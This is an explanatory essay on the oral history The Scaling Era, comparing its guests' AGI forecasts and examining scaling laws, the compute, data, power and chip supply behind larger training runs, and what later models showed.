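# The Scaling Era on Scaling Laws, Compute and Forecasts of AI's Impact

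## The book and the dates its guests gave for AGI

*The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* is a collection of interview excerpts about artificial intelligence. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, compiled it with Gavin Leech, the podcast's former head of research, and Stripe Press published it in 2025. The speakers include the heads of several leading AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with engineers, economists and independent writers. Scaling is the practice of training larger models on more data with more computation, in the expectation that they will become more capable. *Between Hype and History*, a spring 2026 review essay in American Affairs, says that most of Patel's guests take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously and that many think it might arrive within ten years.

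A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Guests defined AGI differently, so the dates they gave were for different machines.

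Apple's store page for *The Scaling Era* dates the digital edition to 25 March 2025, and the bookseller ebook.de dates the hardcover to 8 October. *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*, Arena's review of the print edition, puts the cutoff for the book's contents at November 2024, so the hardcover was already eleven months out of date when it was published.

The years in the book's title, 2019 to 2025, mark an era in AI research, but the interviews cover a much shorter stretch of it. Patel started the podcast in mid-2020 as a student in Texas, under the name *The Lunar Society*, and his early guests were mostly academics and authors discussing subjects other than AI. His best-known AI interviews began in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Patel (2025), in *Will LLMs lead to an artificial general intelligence?*, an authorised excerpt from the book, writes that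 he spent much of 2023 and 2024 talking to the people who build and study these models. The appendix reprints Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods that exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, but no guest was forecasting from 2019 or had seen the models of 2025. To interpret an answer such as "three years", the reader needs to know when the guest gave it.

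Patel and Leech arranged the excerpts by question. The eight chapters cover scaling, evals (tests of what a model can do), internals, safety, inputs, impact, explosion and timelines. Each opens with their own synthesis, then moves between about a dozen excerpts. Notes in the margins define the jargon. In the first chapter, Amodei admits on page 23 that nobody knows why scaling works. Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, follows on page 24, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on page 26. Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a comparison to biological evolution on page 27. The interviews with Kaplan and with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had never appeared on the podcast. In *AMA*, an episode he recorded for the launch, Patel said he had not seen how some of his guests' ideas connected until he read them in this order.

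### The Timelines chapter

In the last and shortest chapter, which runs six pages, Patel and Leech print the guests' predictions of when AGI will arrive. According to American Affairs, this is the only direct comparison in a book drawn from some twenty interviews. The predictions range from 2025 to 2040, and some guests declined to give one.

According to a footnote to the chapter's title, "each interviewee uses a different definition of AGI". Arena counts this among the most revealing sentences in the book, and the differing definitions do make the guests' dates much harder to compare. A spread of fifteen years could mean that the guests disagree about how fast AI is improving, or equally that they agree about the pace but mean different things by AGI. The spread also understates the group's doubt, because guests who think the question unanswerable give no date.

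The podcast transcripts are more useful here because Patel often pressed his guests on what they meant. He asked Amodei when AGI would arrive in August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. That October he asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, in *Paul Christiano*. The title of Patel's 2024 episode with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, includes Aschenbrenner's date. Kaplan's date comes from the book, as reported in Arena's review, and refers to the computing power he thinks AGI needs. The forecaster Ege Erdil gave Patel his date in April 2025, too late for the book. Patel gave his own that summer in Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a podcast interview about the book.

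| Speaker | Interview | Date given | Stated probability | Test in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | August 2023 | Two or three years, so 2025 to 2026 | None; it "could happen" | Over an hour's conversation, comes across as a generally well-educated person |
| Shane Legg | October 2023 | 2028 | 50% | Does the cognitive tasks people typically do, and determined testers find no exception |
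| Paul Christiano | October 2023 | 2030 and 2040 | 15% and 40% | Capable of building a Dyson sphere |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 2027 | None in the title | "AGI", with no definition in the title |
| Jared Kaplan | By November 2024 | 2030 | 10 to 30% that he is "just kind of nuts" | A training run large enough for AGI |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025 | About 2045 | None | A drop-in replacement for a remote worker |
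| Dwarkesh Patel | Mid-2025 | About 2032 | None | Learns on the job as an employee does |

Amodei's answer is the easiest to misquote because his date was for a modest threshold. Asked when AI would be "kind of human level", he said that it depended on the threshold. He thought that in two or three years a model could seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so, unless companies or governments slowed things down for safety reasons. He added that such a model might not endanger humanity's survival, take over most AI research, or seriously change how the economy works, and that those could come at various later times.

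Patel asked how a machine could pass for an educated person and still fail to replace one. Amodei answered that research needs something that speeds up the thousand best experts, so a system slightly better than the average person adds little. He added that companies run into difficulties when they try to fit a model into their work, however clever it is.

Legg set a harder test for AGI, which he defines as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. The machine would first have to match human performance on a broad suite of tests. People would then look for any task that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they tried hard and found none, he would accept that AGI had probably arrived.

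Legg's date is also much older than the interview. Patel read him a 2011 blog post in which Legg gave a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Such a distribution has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean past the median, the year by which the odds are even. The two figures imply a median of about 2027, whether one counts from 2011 or from 2001, when Legg first formed the view. His even-odds year therefore moved by roughly one year between 2011 and 2023, while deep learning went from a niche method to the basis of ChatGPT. Legg expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and his answer was that he had only given a 50 per cent chance.

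Patel instead asked Christiano when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the output of a star. Christiano took this to mean around a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that falls on Earth. He gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040, and added that these numbers were six to nine months old.

When Patel asked why his estimate was so low, Christiano considered a system trained with about 100,000 times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that it would be as smart as a person in the ways that matter, and another 50 per cent chance that it could go to work without much "schlep", his word for the labour of gathering data and rearranging jobs around it. Together these give 25 per cent. He wanted to subtract something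 for deliberate slowdowns, clumsy deployment and the possibility that nobody builds so large a system in time, which brings the figure down towards his 15 per cent. He called the numbers "pretty made up", and noticed that the same reasoning would give him about 60 per cent by 2040 instead of 40.

The forecasts are closer than they look, because Christiano, Legg and Amodei differed less about when machines would be clever than about what to count as the end point. Christiano also told Patel that he put even odds on AI having "basically the smarts" to do the job within three years. That would be about 2026, a little earlier than Legg's even odds on 2028. Most of the gap between 15 and 50 per cent comes from the work of deployment and the heavy industry that a Dyson sphere requires. Amodei had made the same distinction between what a model can do and what the economy gets out of it.

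### Answers side by side

Patel and Leech do none of this sorting in the Timelines chapter. Throughout the book, they set conflicting answers next to each other and mostly leave the reader to judge. Arena finds this frustrating at times but defends it as an honest portrait of uncertainty. The hosts of the Bankless interview, who had read the book, however, cite a closing section in which Patel gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2040 and expects that AI will more likely than not be good for humanity.

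Because the book arranges interview excerpts by theme, answers given many months apart can seem to come from the same conversation. Patel interviewed Sutskever in early 2023 and Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose writing on scaling influenced several of the other guests, in August 2024. A careful guest could change his mind in those eighteen months. Christiano thought his 40 per cent probably dated from before he had seen GPT-4 or even ChatGPT, and he said that every tenfold increase in training compute would leave him with a slightly different guess. A reader who compares two undated answers may therefore mistake an old opinion for a disagreement.

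On the podcast, Patel could also ask one guest to respond to another's forecast, but the book's excerpts include such an exchange only if he raised the point during the interview. He told Christiano what Amodei had said two months earlier and asked why he did not accept it. Christiano answered that he had nothing good to extrapolate from. He said that one can project how well a model will predict text, but that it is very hard to get from there to a date at which it does useful research. He also suspected that Amodei's probability was bunched around particular years, while his own was spread more evenly over the years ahead.

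A more serious complaint is that the book includes too few sceptics. American Affairs points out that it has nothing from Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who regards large language models as a dead end, or from Gary Marcus, who has long argued that scaling will hit fundamental limits. Most of the dissent on whether current models are intelligent at all comes from François Chollet, who created a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI. On Goodreads, Mindaugas Mozūras complains of a passage where one sentence of pessimism comes before pages of enthusiasm, and Sebastian Gebski wanted a sceptic's voice among people with so much invested in the technology. There is more dissent on economics, where Tyler Cowen of George Mason University explains why he does not expect explosive growth.

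The book can be defended on the grounds that it records one community's thinking and doesn't claim to survey the field. American Affairs calls it "a community talking to itself" and sees great value in overhearing the conversation. Leech, in a note on Goodreads, describes "oral history" in the title as "an admission of fragility and modesty", although he also thinks the book is the best introduction to its subject. This defence seems fair for most of the chapters, because a reader who wants to know what people at the leading laboratories believed in 2024 will learn more from Amodei and Sutskever than from their critics.

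The range of 2025 to 2040 summarizes the opinions of people whom Patel found worth two weeks of preparation, and it may not represent expert opinion more broadly. Erdil's forecast of 2045, from an episode released within weeks of the digital edition, would alone have widened the range by five years. American Affairs argues that mere hype would have produced more uniform answers. The variety is some evidence that the guests were sincere, but their dates could still all be too early.

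### Which dates have come due

Amodei's window closed in August 2026, and by the test he set, his forecast came true before then. Patel had described that test to Christiano as a Turing test of about an hour for an educated person, and in mid-2025 Patel mentioned in passing to Bankless that AI had already passed the Turing test. In the same interview, he compared the models to an employee with amnesia, who learns what you want during one session and forgets it by the next. Such a system can do well for an hour and badly over a month, which is close to the distinction Amodei had made in 2023. Amodei's success is therefore weak evidence about the later thresholds he had set aside.

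A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Amodei's 2023 answer with a statement he made about eighteen months later. In the later statement, he expected AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The commenter finds the two forecasts consistent because they describe different things. That is a better reading than treating both as forecasts of "AGI", which would suggest that his date slipped by a year. If anything, the second forecast is bolder, because it leaves very little time between AI that converses well and AI that matches a nation of experts. The early years in that forecast are nearly over, so 2030 is the date to judge it by.

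On Google DeepMind's own podcast, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg again gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, the forecast now refers to "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In 2023 he called this simply AGI. He now reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

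In a mid-2025 interview, Patel argued against guests who put AGI two years off, and guessed that AI would be able to learn on the job like a person by about 2032. He thought an AI might be able to do his taxes by 2028, including chasing invoices. The 2032 guess is hard to reconcile fully with the 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 that he gave in the book. If 2032 stands for even odds, the following eight years add only ten points, so he must think that AGI will either come fairly soon or may take a very long time. That would fit his remark in the same interview that the rapid growth in training compute cannot last much beyond 2030. However, the two figures describe different tests, and he wrote them months apart. By December 2025 Patel was calling himself "moderately bearish" about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term.

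The first of Christiano's two dates, 2030, is still ahead. Neither the publisher's description nor the reviews in Arena and American Affairs name him among the book's speakers, so his 2023 figures are best credited to the podcast alone. He told Patel he would revise them based on what each further increase in training compute produced and how fast the economic value of AI systems grew. He thought economic value would be easier to extrapolate once systems were doing real jobs, but he expected a clear trend only a year or two before the transformation.

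## Why scaling worked and how far it would go

Most of the guests' forecast dates depend on a guess about whether larger training runs would keep producing better models. Their firmest evidence was the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text.

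### The formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Amodei was one of the co-authors. They found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in the training compute, as long as the other two are not holding the model back. For compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, the law is

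L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to 2.67, and a second tenfold increase would take it to 2.38. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. Progress under this law is steady, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before.

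The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula:

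L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because even a perfect predictor can't be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28 from more than 400 models.

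Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan's team about how to use more compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had recommended in 2020 making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

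Later researchers corrected both papers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces most of the 2020 preference for large models to two choices. Kaplan's team left out embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and they used small models, in which that table is a large share of the total. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil (the forecaster who gave Patel the date of 2045) and colleagues refitted the 2022 formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours of a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the printed numbers worse. Those numbers implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected values (E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366) imply about 20.

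The corrected formula shows where each model's loss comes from. The third row is a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, split equally between size and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
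| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little data. The last step in the table removes a third of the loss above the floor but cuts total loss by less than 3 per cent, far short of 11 per cent. The 11 per cent figure therefore applies to the range of models that researchers fitted, and the reduction shrinks as models approach the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies find an exponent near 0.05 when they leave out the floor, and that Hoffmann's own data give the same figure.

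It is less clear how far such a formula can be trusted beyond the data used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula's errors grow as it is extrapolated to larger runs. But OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### Why the guests thought it worked

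Amodei told Patel that "we still don't know" why scaling works, but he offered a guess. Language has a few very common patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones. Each tenfold increase in scale would let a model learn more of the tail. This would explain why the gains continue and why they require ever larger increases in scale, but Amodei said it didn't explain why the curve is smooth.

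He was more confident about what the curve can't predict. Loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, he said, but nobody could tell in advance when a model would learn to add or write code. He compared this to being able to predict the average weather but not the weather on a particular day. Some of these abilities may seem to appear suddenly partly because of how people mark the answers. A model's chance of giving the right sum can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand while nearly all its answers are still wrong. Even so, a formula for loss is little help in forecasting when AI will do research. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 1 per cent below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

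Amodei mentioned a more mathematical idea from Kaplan, his chief scientist. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw format allows and so lie on a surface, or manifold, with a modest number of dimensions, d. A network with N parameters can divide that surface into roughly N patches and fit a simple function to each. The width of a patch shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a straight-line fit is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss to the square of the error, so loss falls as N^(−4/d). Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for parameters would put d at about 53. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in small networks trained to imitate other networks, a setup that let them vary the dimension. The theory explains why loss falls smoothly, but Amodei knew of it and still thought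 the question was open.

Neither idea explains why better prediction should amount to intelligence. In a March 2023 interview transcribed by Metacast, Sutskever argued that it does, because a model has to understand the reality that produced the next token to predict it well. A model that predicts the end of a detective story, for example, has to work out who did it. Sutskever also thought such a model could go beyond its human sources, since one could ask it what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person existed. He called this argument controversial. It explains why understanding would help with prediction, but a model might also reach a low loss by shallower means, and sceptics start from that possibility.

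Shulman's evidence came from animals. In June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he told Patel about the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts the neurons in different species' brains by dissolving the tissue and counting the nuclei. On her counts, the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain scaled up, about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans also have a longer childhood, which Shulman compared to a longer training run. Other animals did not evolve the same way because a long childhood is dangerous, a risk that neural networks don't face during training. If a small mammal has a 50 per cent chance of dying every few months, extending its learning period from three months to thirty cuts the expected benefit about a thousandfold.

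The comparison makes it more plausible that scale can produce large differences in ability, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Shulman himself said that, by the Chinchilla rule, a human-sized brain should have millions of years of education. People manage with about twenty, so brains must learn much more efficiently. He added that among living people, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at only 0.25 to 0.3.

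### The case against

Chollet accepts that larger models do better on tests, but he argued to Patel in *Francois Chollet* (June 2024) that the tests measure the wrong thing. He thinks of a language model as a store of small programs, or reusable patterns for solving a kind of problem. Given a school maths question, the model fetches the right pattern and puts in the new numbers. Scaling enlarges the store and makes the model more useful. Chollet calls this use of stored patterns "skill" and reserves "intelligence" for the ability to handle an unfamiliar task by building a new program on the spot from pieces of old ones.

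This matters outside the laboratory because the world keeps changing. Chollet argued that no amount of training can cover everything a worker will meet, and that if it could, people would have evolved fixed instincts instead of the capacity to learn.

His benchmark, ARC, is meant to separate the two. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only concepts a young child has, such as counting and symmetry, and every puzzle is new. Average people scored about 85 per cent. The best language-model approach at the time had reached 35 per cent, after its developers trained the model on millions of artificial puzzles and had it adjust its parameters again for each test item. Without the adjustment for each item, it scored 1 or 2 per cent.

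Patel answered with a case where a model seemed to adapt anyway. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar and dictionary of a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model could translate it. He also reported that believers in scaling expected to add some form of on-the-spot reasoning to a large model without much difficulty. Chollet replied that this addition "is everything". Their disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since both thought that something had to be added to next-token prediction. Even Gwern, whose "The Scaling Hypothesis" is excerpted in the book's appendix, describes intelligence as a search over many small programs, though he expects compute, data and trial and error to supply the search.

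The appendix also reprints the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will scaling work?* (December 2023), an essay in which Patel argues both sides through an invented Skeptic and Believer. The Skeptic warns of a shortage of training text and argues that a falling loss proves little, because models already beat people at next-token prediction while being much less capable overall. The Skeptic also says that MMLU rewards memory, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born, and that GPT-4 scored only 1.7 per cent on SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real software. A model could also know the name of Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, fail to name her son.

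The Skeptic's most testable claim is about reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. RL had worked for the board game Go, where a win is always a clear signal of success, but reasoning in general has no such signal. The Skeptic says nobody had shown that RL could give a language model new abilities rather than just bring out those it already had. The Believer replies that RL needs a model good enough to succeed occasionally. Once the model gets one attempt in a hundred right, training can reward that attempt, and its success rate climbs. Patel gave the Believer's side a 70 per cent chance of being right and the Skeptic's side 30 per cent.

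### What later models showed

These arguments mix two claims. The first is that pre-training alone, at a large enough scale, would lead to AGI. The second is that more compute, used in whatever way works best, would keep improving models. Evidence since the interviews has counted against the first claim and supported the second.

By December 2024 many people had begun to doubt pre-training. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) recommended an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on the lack of any convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. People were now talking about using compute while the model answers. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model so far, but it scored lower in mathematics than the company's cheaper o3-mini. This result counts against the view that size is enough, but it is consistent with the scaling laws, which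 predict loss and allow for ever smaller gains.

The o3 models were reasoning models, trained with RL to write out long chains of reasoning before they answered. In 2023, Amodei had told Patel that if models stopped improving, he would blame next-word prediction for giving too little weight to the rare tokens that matter, and would turn to some kind of RL. Sutskever had also told Patel that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but was probably not quite the form AGI would take. So the guests' arguments mostly did not depend on pre-training alone.

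Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80 per cent on ARC within a year, but six months later o3 scored 87.5 per cent using a very large amount of compute. He had also said that it matters how a model gets its score, and OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in o3's training. Chollet nevertheless accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, and he has since published harder versions of the test. He was right that a plain language model lacked an ingredient, though believers in scaling were also right that laboratories could add it quickly and that it would improve with compute.

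Patel himself became more doubtful during 2025. In *What are we scaling?*, Patel (2025) pointed to companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that teaching models each skill in advance would be a waste if they were about to learn on the job as people do. His guests that autumn had similar worries. Believers in scaling often quote Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", but Sutton objected that language models imitate what people wrote and do not learn from the results of their own actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained that RL extracts very little from a long attempt because it judges every step by the final result. When Sutskever returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in November, he talked about why people generalize better than models and described his new firm as "squarely an age of research company".

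In 2023 Amodei said that models were only beginning to prove fairly simple theorems and made "really dumb mistakes". In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One of the first analyses, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), reports that the papers fully solve 63 per cent of these problems, and that 42 per cent come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Leech is also the co-author of *The Scaling Era*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) puts the Lean version at 17 million lines. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) says that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few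 months.

These results are very hard to explain as a model retrieving stored answers, since nobody knew the answers. Chollet had defined real reasoning as building a new program from pieces of existing ones, and some of the proofs fit that description closely. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative". The Skeptic's doubt about RL also looks much weaker. However, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much RL contributed compared with pre-training or longer thinking.

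The remaining objection is that such methods need a clear signal of success, which most jobs lack. Mathematics has one because a computer can check a proof, just as Go has a clear winner. Even in mathematics, OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9 per cent. The typical result took around three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, but Leech and colleagues infer that the strongest one, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, took much more. That suggests more compute still produces harder results, but the formulas of 2020 and 2022 cannot predict how much is needed, because they describe only pre-training.

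## Whether data, chips, power or money would run out

If larger training runs keep producing better models, the date of AGI depends on how large a run it requires and when someone can supply the data, chips, power and money. The Inputs chapter of *The Scaling Era* covers the supply of these inputs. Kaplan gives the most specific estimate of the size required. According to Arena, he expects an AGI training run by 2030 that would take 10^29 or 10^30 FLOP. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25.

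### How much compute AGI might need

No theory yields such a number, so forecasters compare training with the natural processes that produced human intelligence. Patel told Bankless that a person growing from birth to 18 uses roughly 10^24 FLOP, and that the whole of evolution used roughly 10^40. The childhood figure comes from multiplying the 570 million seconds in eighteen years by 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate of the brain's speed. Cotra did a similar calculation for evolution in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time over roughly a billion years, each with a nervous system about as fast as a nematode worm's, and arrived at 10^41.

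The two figures are so far apart because they rest on different assumptions about what researchers already have. If training is like childhood, people have already designed a good enough brain and the model only has to learn, but if it is like evolution, the compute must also cover the search for that design. Patel thinks training looks more like childhood, since a model picks up chemistry and coding much as a student does, but a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while a model starts with random numbers. If compute grows fourfold each year, going from 10^24 to 10^40 would take about 27 years.

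Frontier models have already used more compute than a human brain uses in childhood without becoming AGI, so the low figure fails as a literal forecast. Most of Cotra's own estimates fell between the extremes. For these, she assumed a network about as capable as the brain and estimated how much training it would need, which depends on how long it waits for feedback. Training takes far less compute when feedback comes after every word than when it comes after a year-long project. In 2020, her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

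Kaplan's date can be checked against the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. The time to a target is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. Starting from 10^25 in November 2024, that gives these dates:

| Growth a year | To 10^29 | To 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
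| 4 times | 6.6 years (mid-2031) | 8.3 years (early 2033) |
| 5 times | 5.7 years (summer 2030) | 7.2 years (early 2032) |
| 8 times, counting better algorithms | 4.4 years (spring 2029) | 5.5 years (mid-2030) |

Judging by the trend alone, Kaplan's forecast is one to three years too early. Reaching his lower figure by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 4.5 times a year, and reaching his higher figure would require about 6.5 times. The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a low-precision estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and starting there makes every date earlier by at most eleven months.

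The last row of the table assumes that algorithms double in efficiency each year, so that effective compute grows twice as fast as physical compute. If Kaplan meant 10^29 or 10^30 with the algorithms of 2024, his date fits. In June 2023, Shulman quoted Patel Epoch's estimates that budgets were doubling every six months, hardware efficiency every two years and algorithmic efficiency in less than one. But he warned that some of the apparent progress in software comes from having more compute for experiments and larger models, so a slowdown in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress as well.

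### Text

Amodei told Patel in August 2023 that he guessed data "will not be a blocker". Although a naive look suggested the industry was not far from running out, he said there were many other sources of data and many ways to generate more. He wouldn't go into details, and added that it might be better if data did become a blocker.

Sceptics worried that training data would run out. Pre-training compute, in FLOP, is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, and the Chinchilla rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 10^29 FLOP would therefore need a model of 29 trillion parameters and about 580 trillion tokens, whereas Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

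Shulman agreed that fresh internet text was running out, but thought that models could make their own exercises. A model can write unit tests (short programs that check whether other programs work) and then practise writing code that passes them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, had already learned Go entirely from games against itself. Laboratories have since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, which supports Amodei's view, although the sceptics were right that text could not sustain the old training method for long. The shift also makes Kaplan's target of 10^29 FLOP harder to interpret, because the total now includes practice and generated data as well as reading.

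### Power and chips

In Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg* (April 2024), Zuckerberg said that companies would hit energy constraints before investment stopped being worthwhile, and that Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Many data centres then drew 50 to 100 megawatts, and a big one perhaps 150. He said that nobody had built a one-gigawatt site, which would use the output of a sizeable nuclear plant, and that nobody would the following year. New power stations and transmission lines, which often cross other people's land, need permits that take years to get, however much money a company has.

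The blog Astral Codex Ten assumed that each GPT generation would need 30 times the energy of the one before. GPT-4 needed 50 gigawatt-hours, so GPT-6 would need 45,000, or about 10 gigawatts for six months.

In October 2024, Dwarkesh Patel put the question to Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and Jon Y, who makes the YouTube channel Asianometry. Dylan Patel thought companies would find the power because electricity makes up only about 10 per cent of the cost of owning and running a cluster, while chips make up about 80 per cent. A company with billions of dollars in idle chips will pay almost anything to switch them on. Elon Musk's xAI had parked 14 mobile gas generators outside its Memphis site, at a price most industries would refuse to pay.

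Both views have held up fairly well. In Patel's *Dylan Patel* (March 2026), the host named power as the bottleneck of 2025, but companies kept building. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre is a site of about 1.1 gigawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counts more than 250 gigawatts of new gas capacity in the American pipeline, though developers never build everything in a pipeline.

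Concern about chips, by contrast, grew. In 2024 Dylan Patel did not expect chips to be the limit in the near term. Nvidia had made nearly six million Hopper chips in two years, and the biggest cluster used only 100,000. He thought 10^30 FLOP was "very possible" in 2028 or 2029, counting the compute for generating data and post-training as well as pre-training. By March 2026 he called chips the biggest bottleneck. AI companies had grown partly by taking over factory capacity that once served phones and personal computers, and there was little left to take. A new chip factory takes two or three years to build, while Amazon has built a data centre in eight months.

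He expects the supply of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) tools, which print the finest patterns on chips, to be the limit by 2028 or 2029. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier. It makes about 70 a year and might reach 100 by 2030. Making a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips takes about two million wafer passes through these tools. One tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year, so making a gigawatt of chips a year requires about three and a half tools. He expects the world to have about 700 tools by the end of the decade. If they were used only for AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts a year.

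That ceiling is high, but ASML can't raise it quickly. Its suppliers include the German lens maker Zeiss, where he guesses fewer than a thousand specialists do the work. He also thinks firms far down the supply chain don't believe the forecasts, and so expand too little. Dwarkesh Patel objected that people had named one hard bottleneck after another, and companies had always found a way around each, for example by generating their own power. He suggested going back to older chip factories that don't need the tools.

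### The cost ladder

A Goodreads reviewer of Patel's book reports that GPT-4 took about $500 million, 25,000 chips and 10 megawatts, that GPT-5 would cost ten times as much, and that GPT-6 would cost ten times as much as GPT-5. A GPT-8-level model, in the same review, would cost 1 per cent of world GDP. The GPT-4 figures are identical to those in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (June 2024), which is probably their source. Aschenbrenner also gave years for the later increases.

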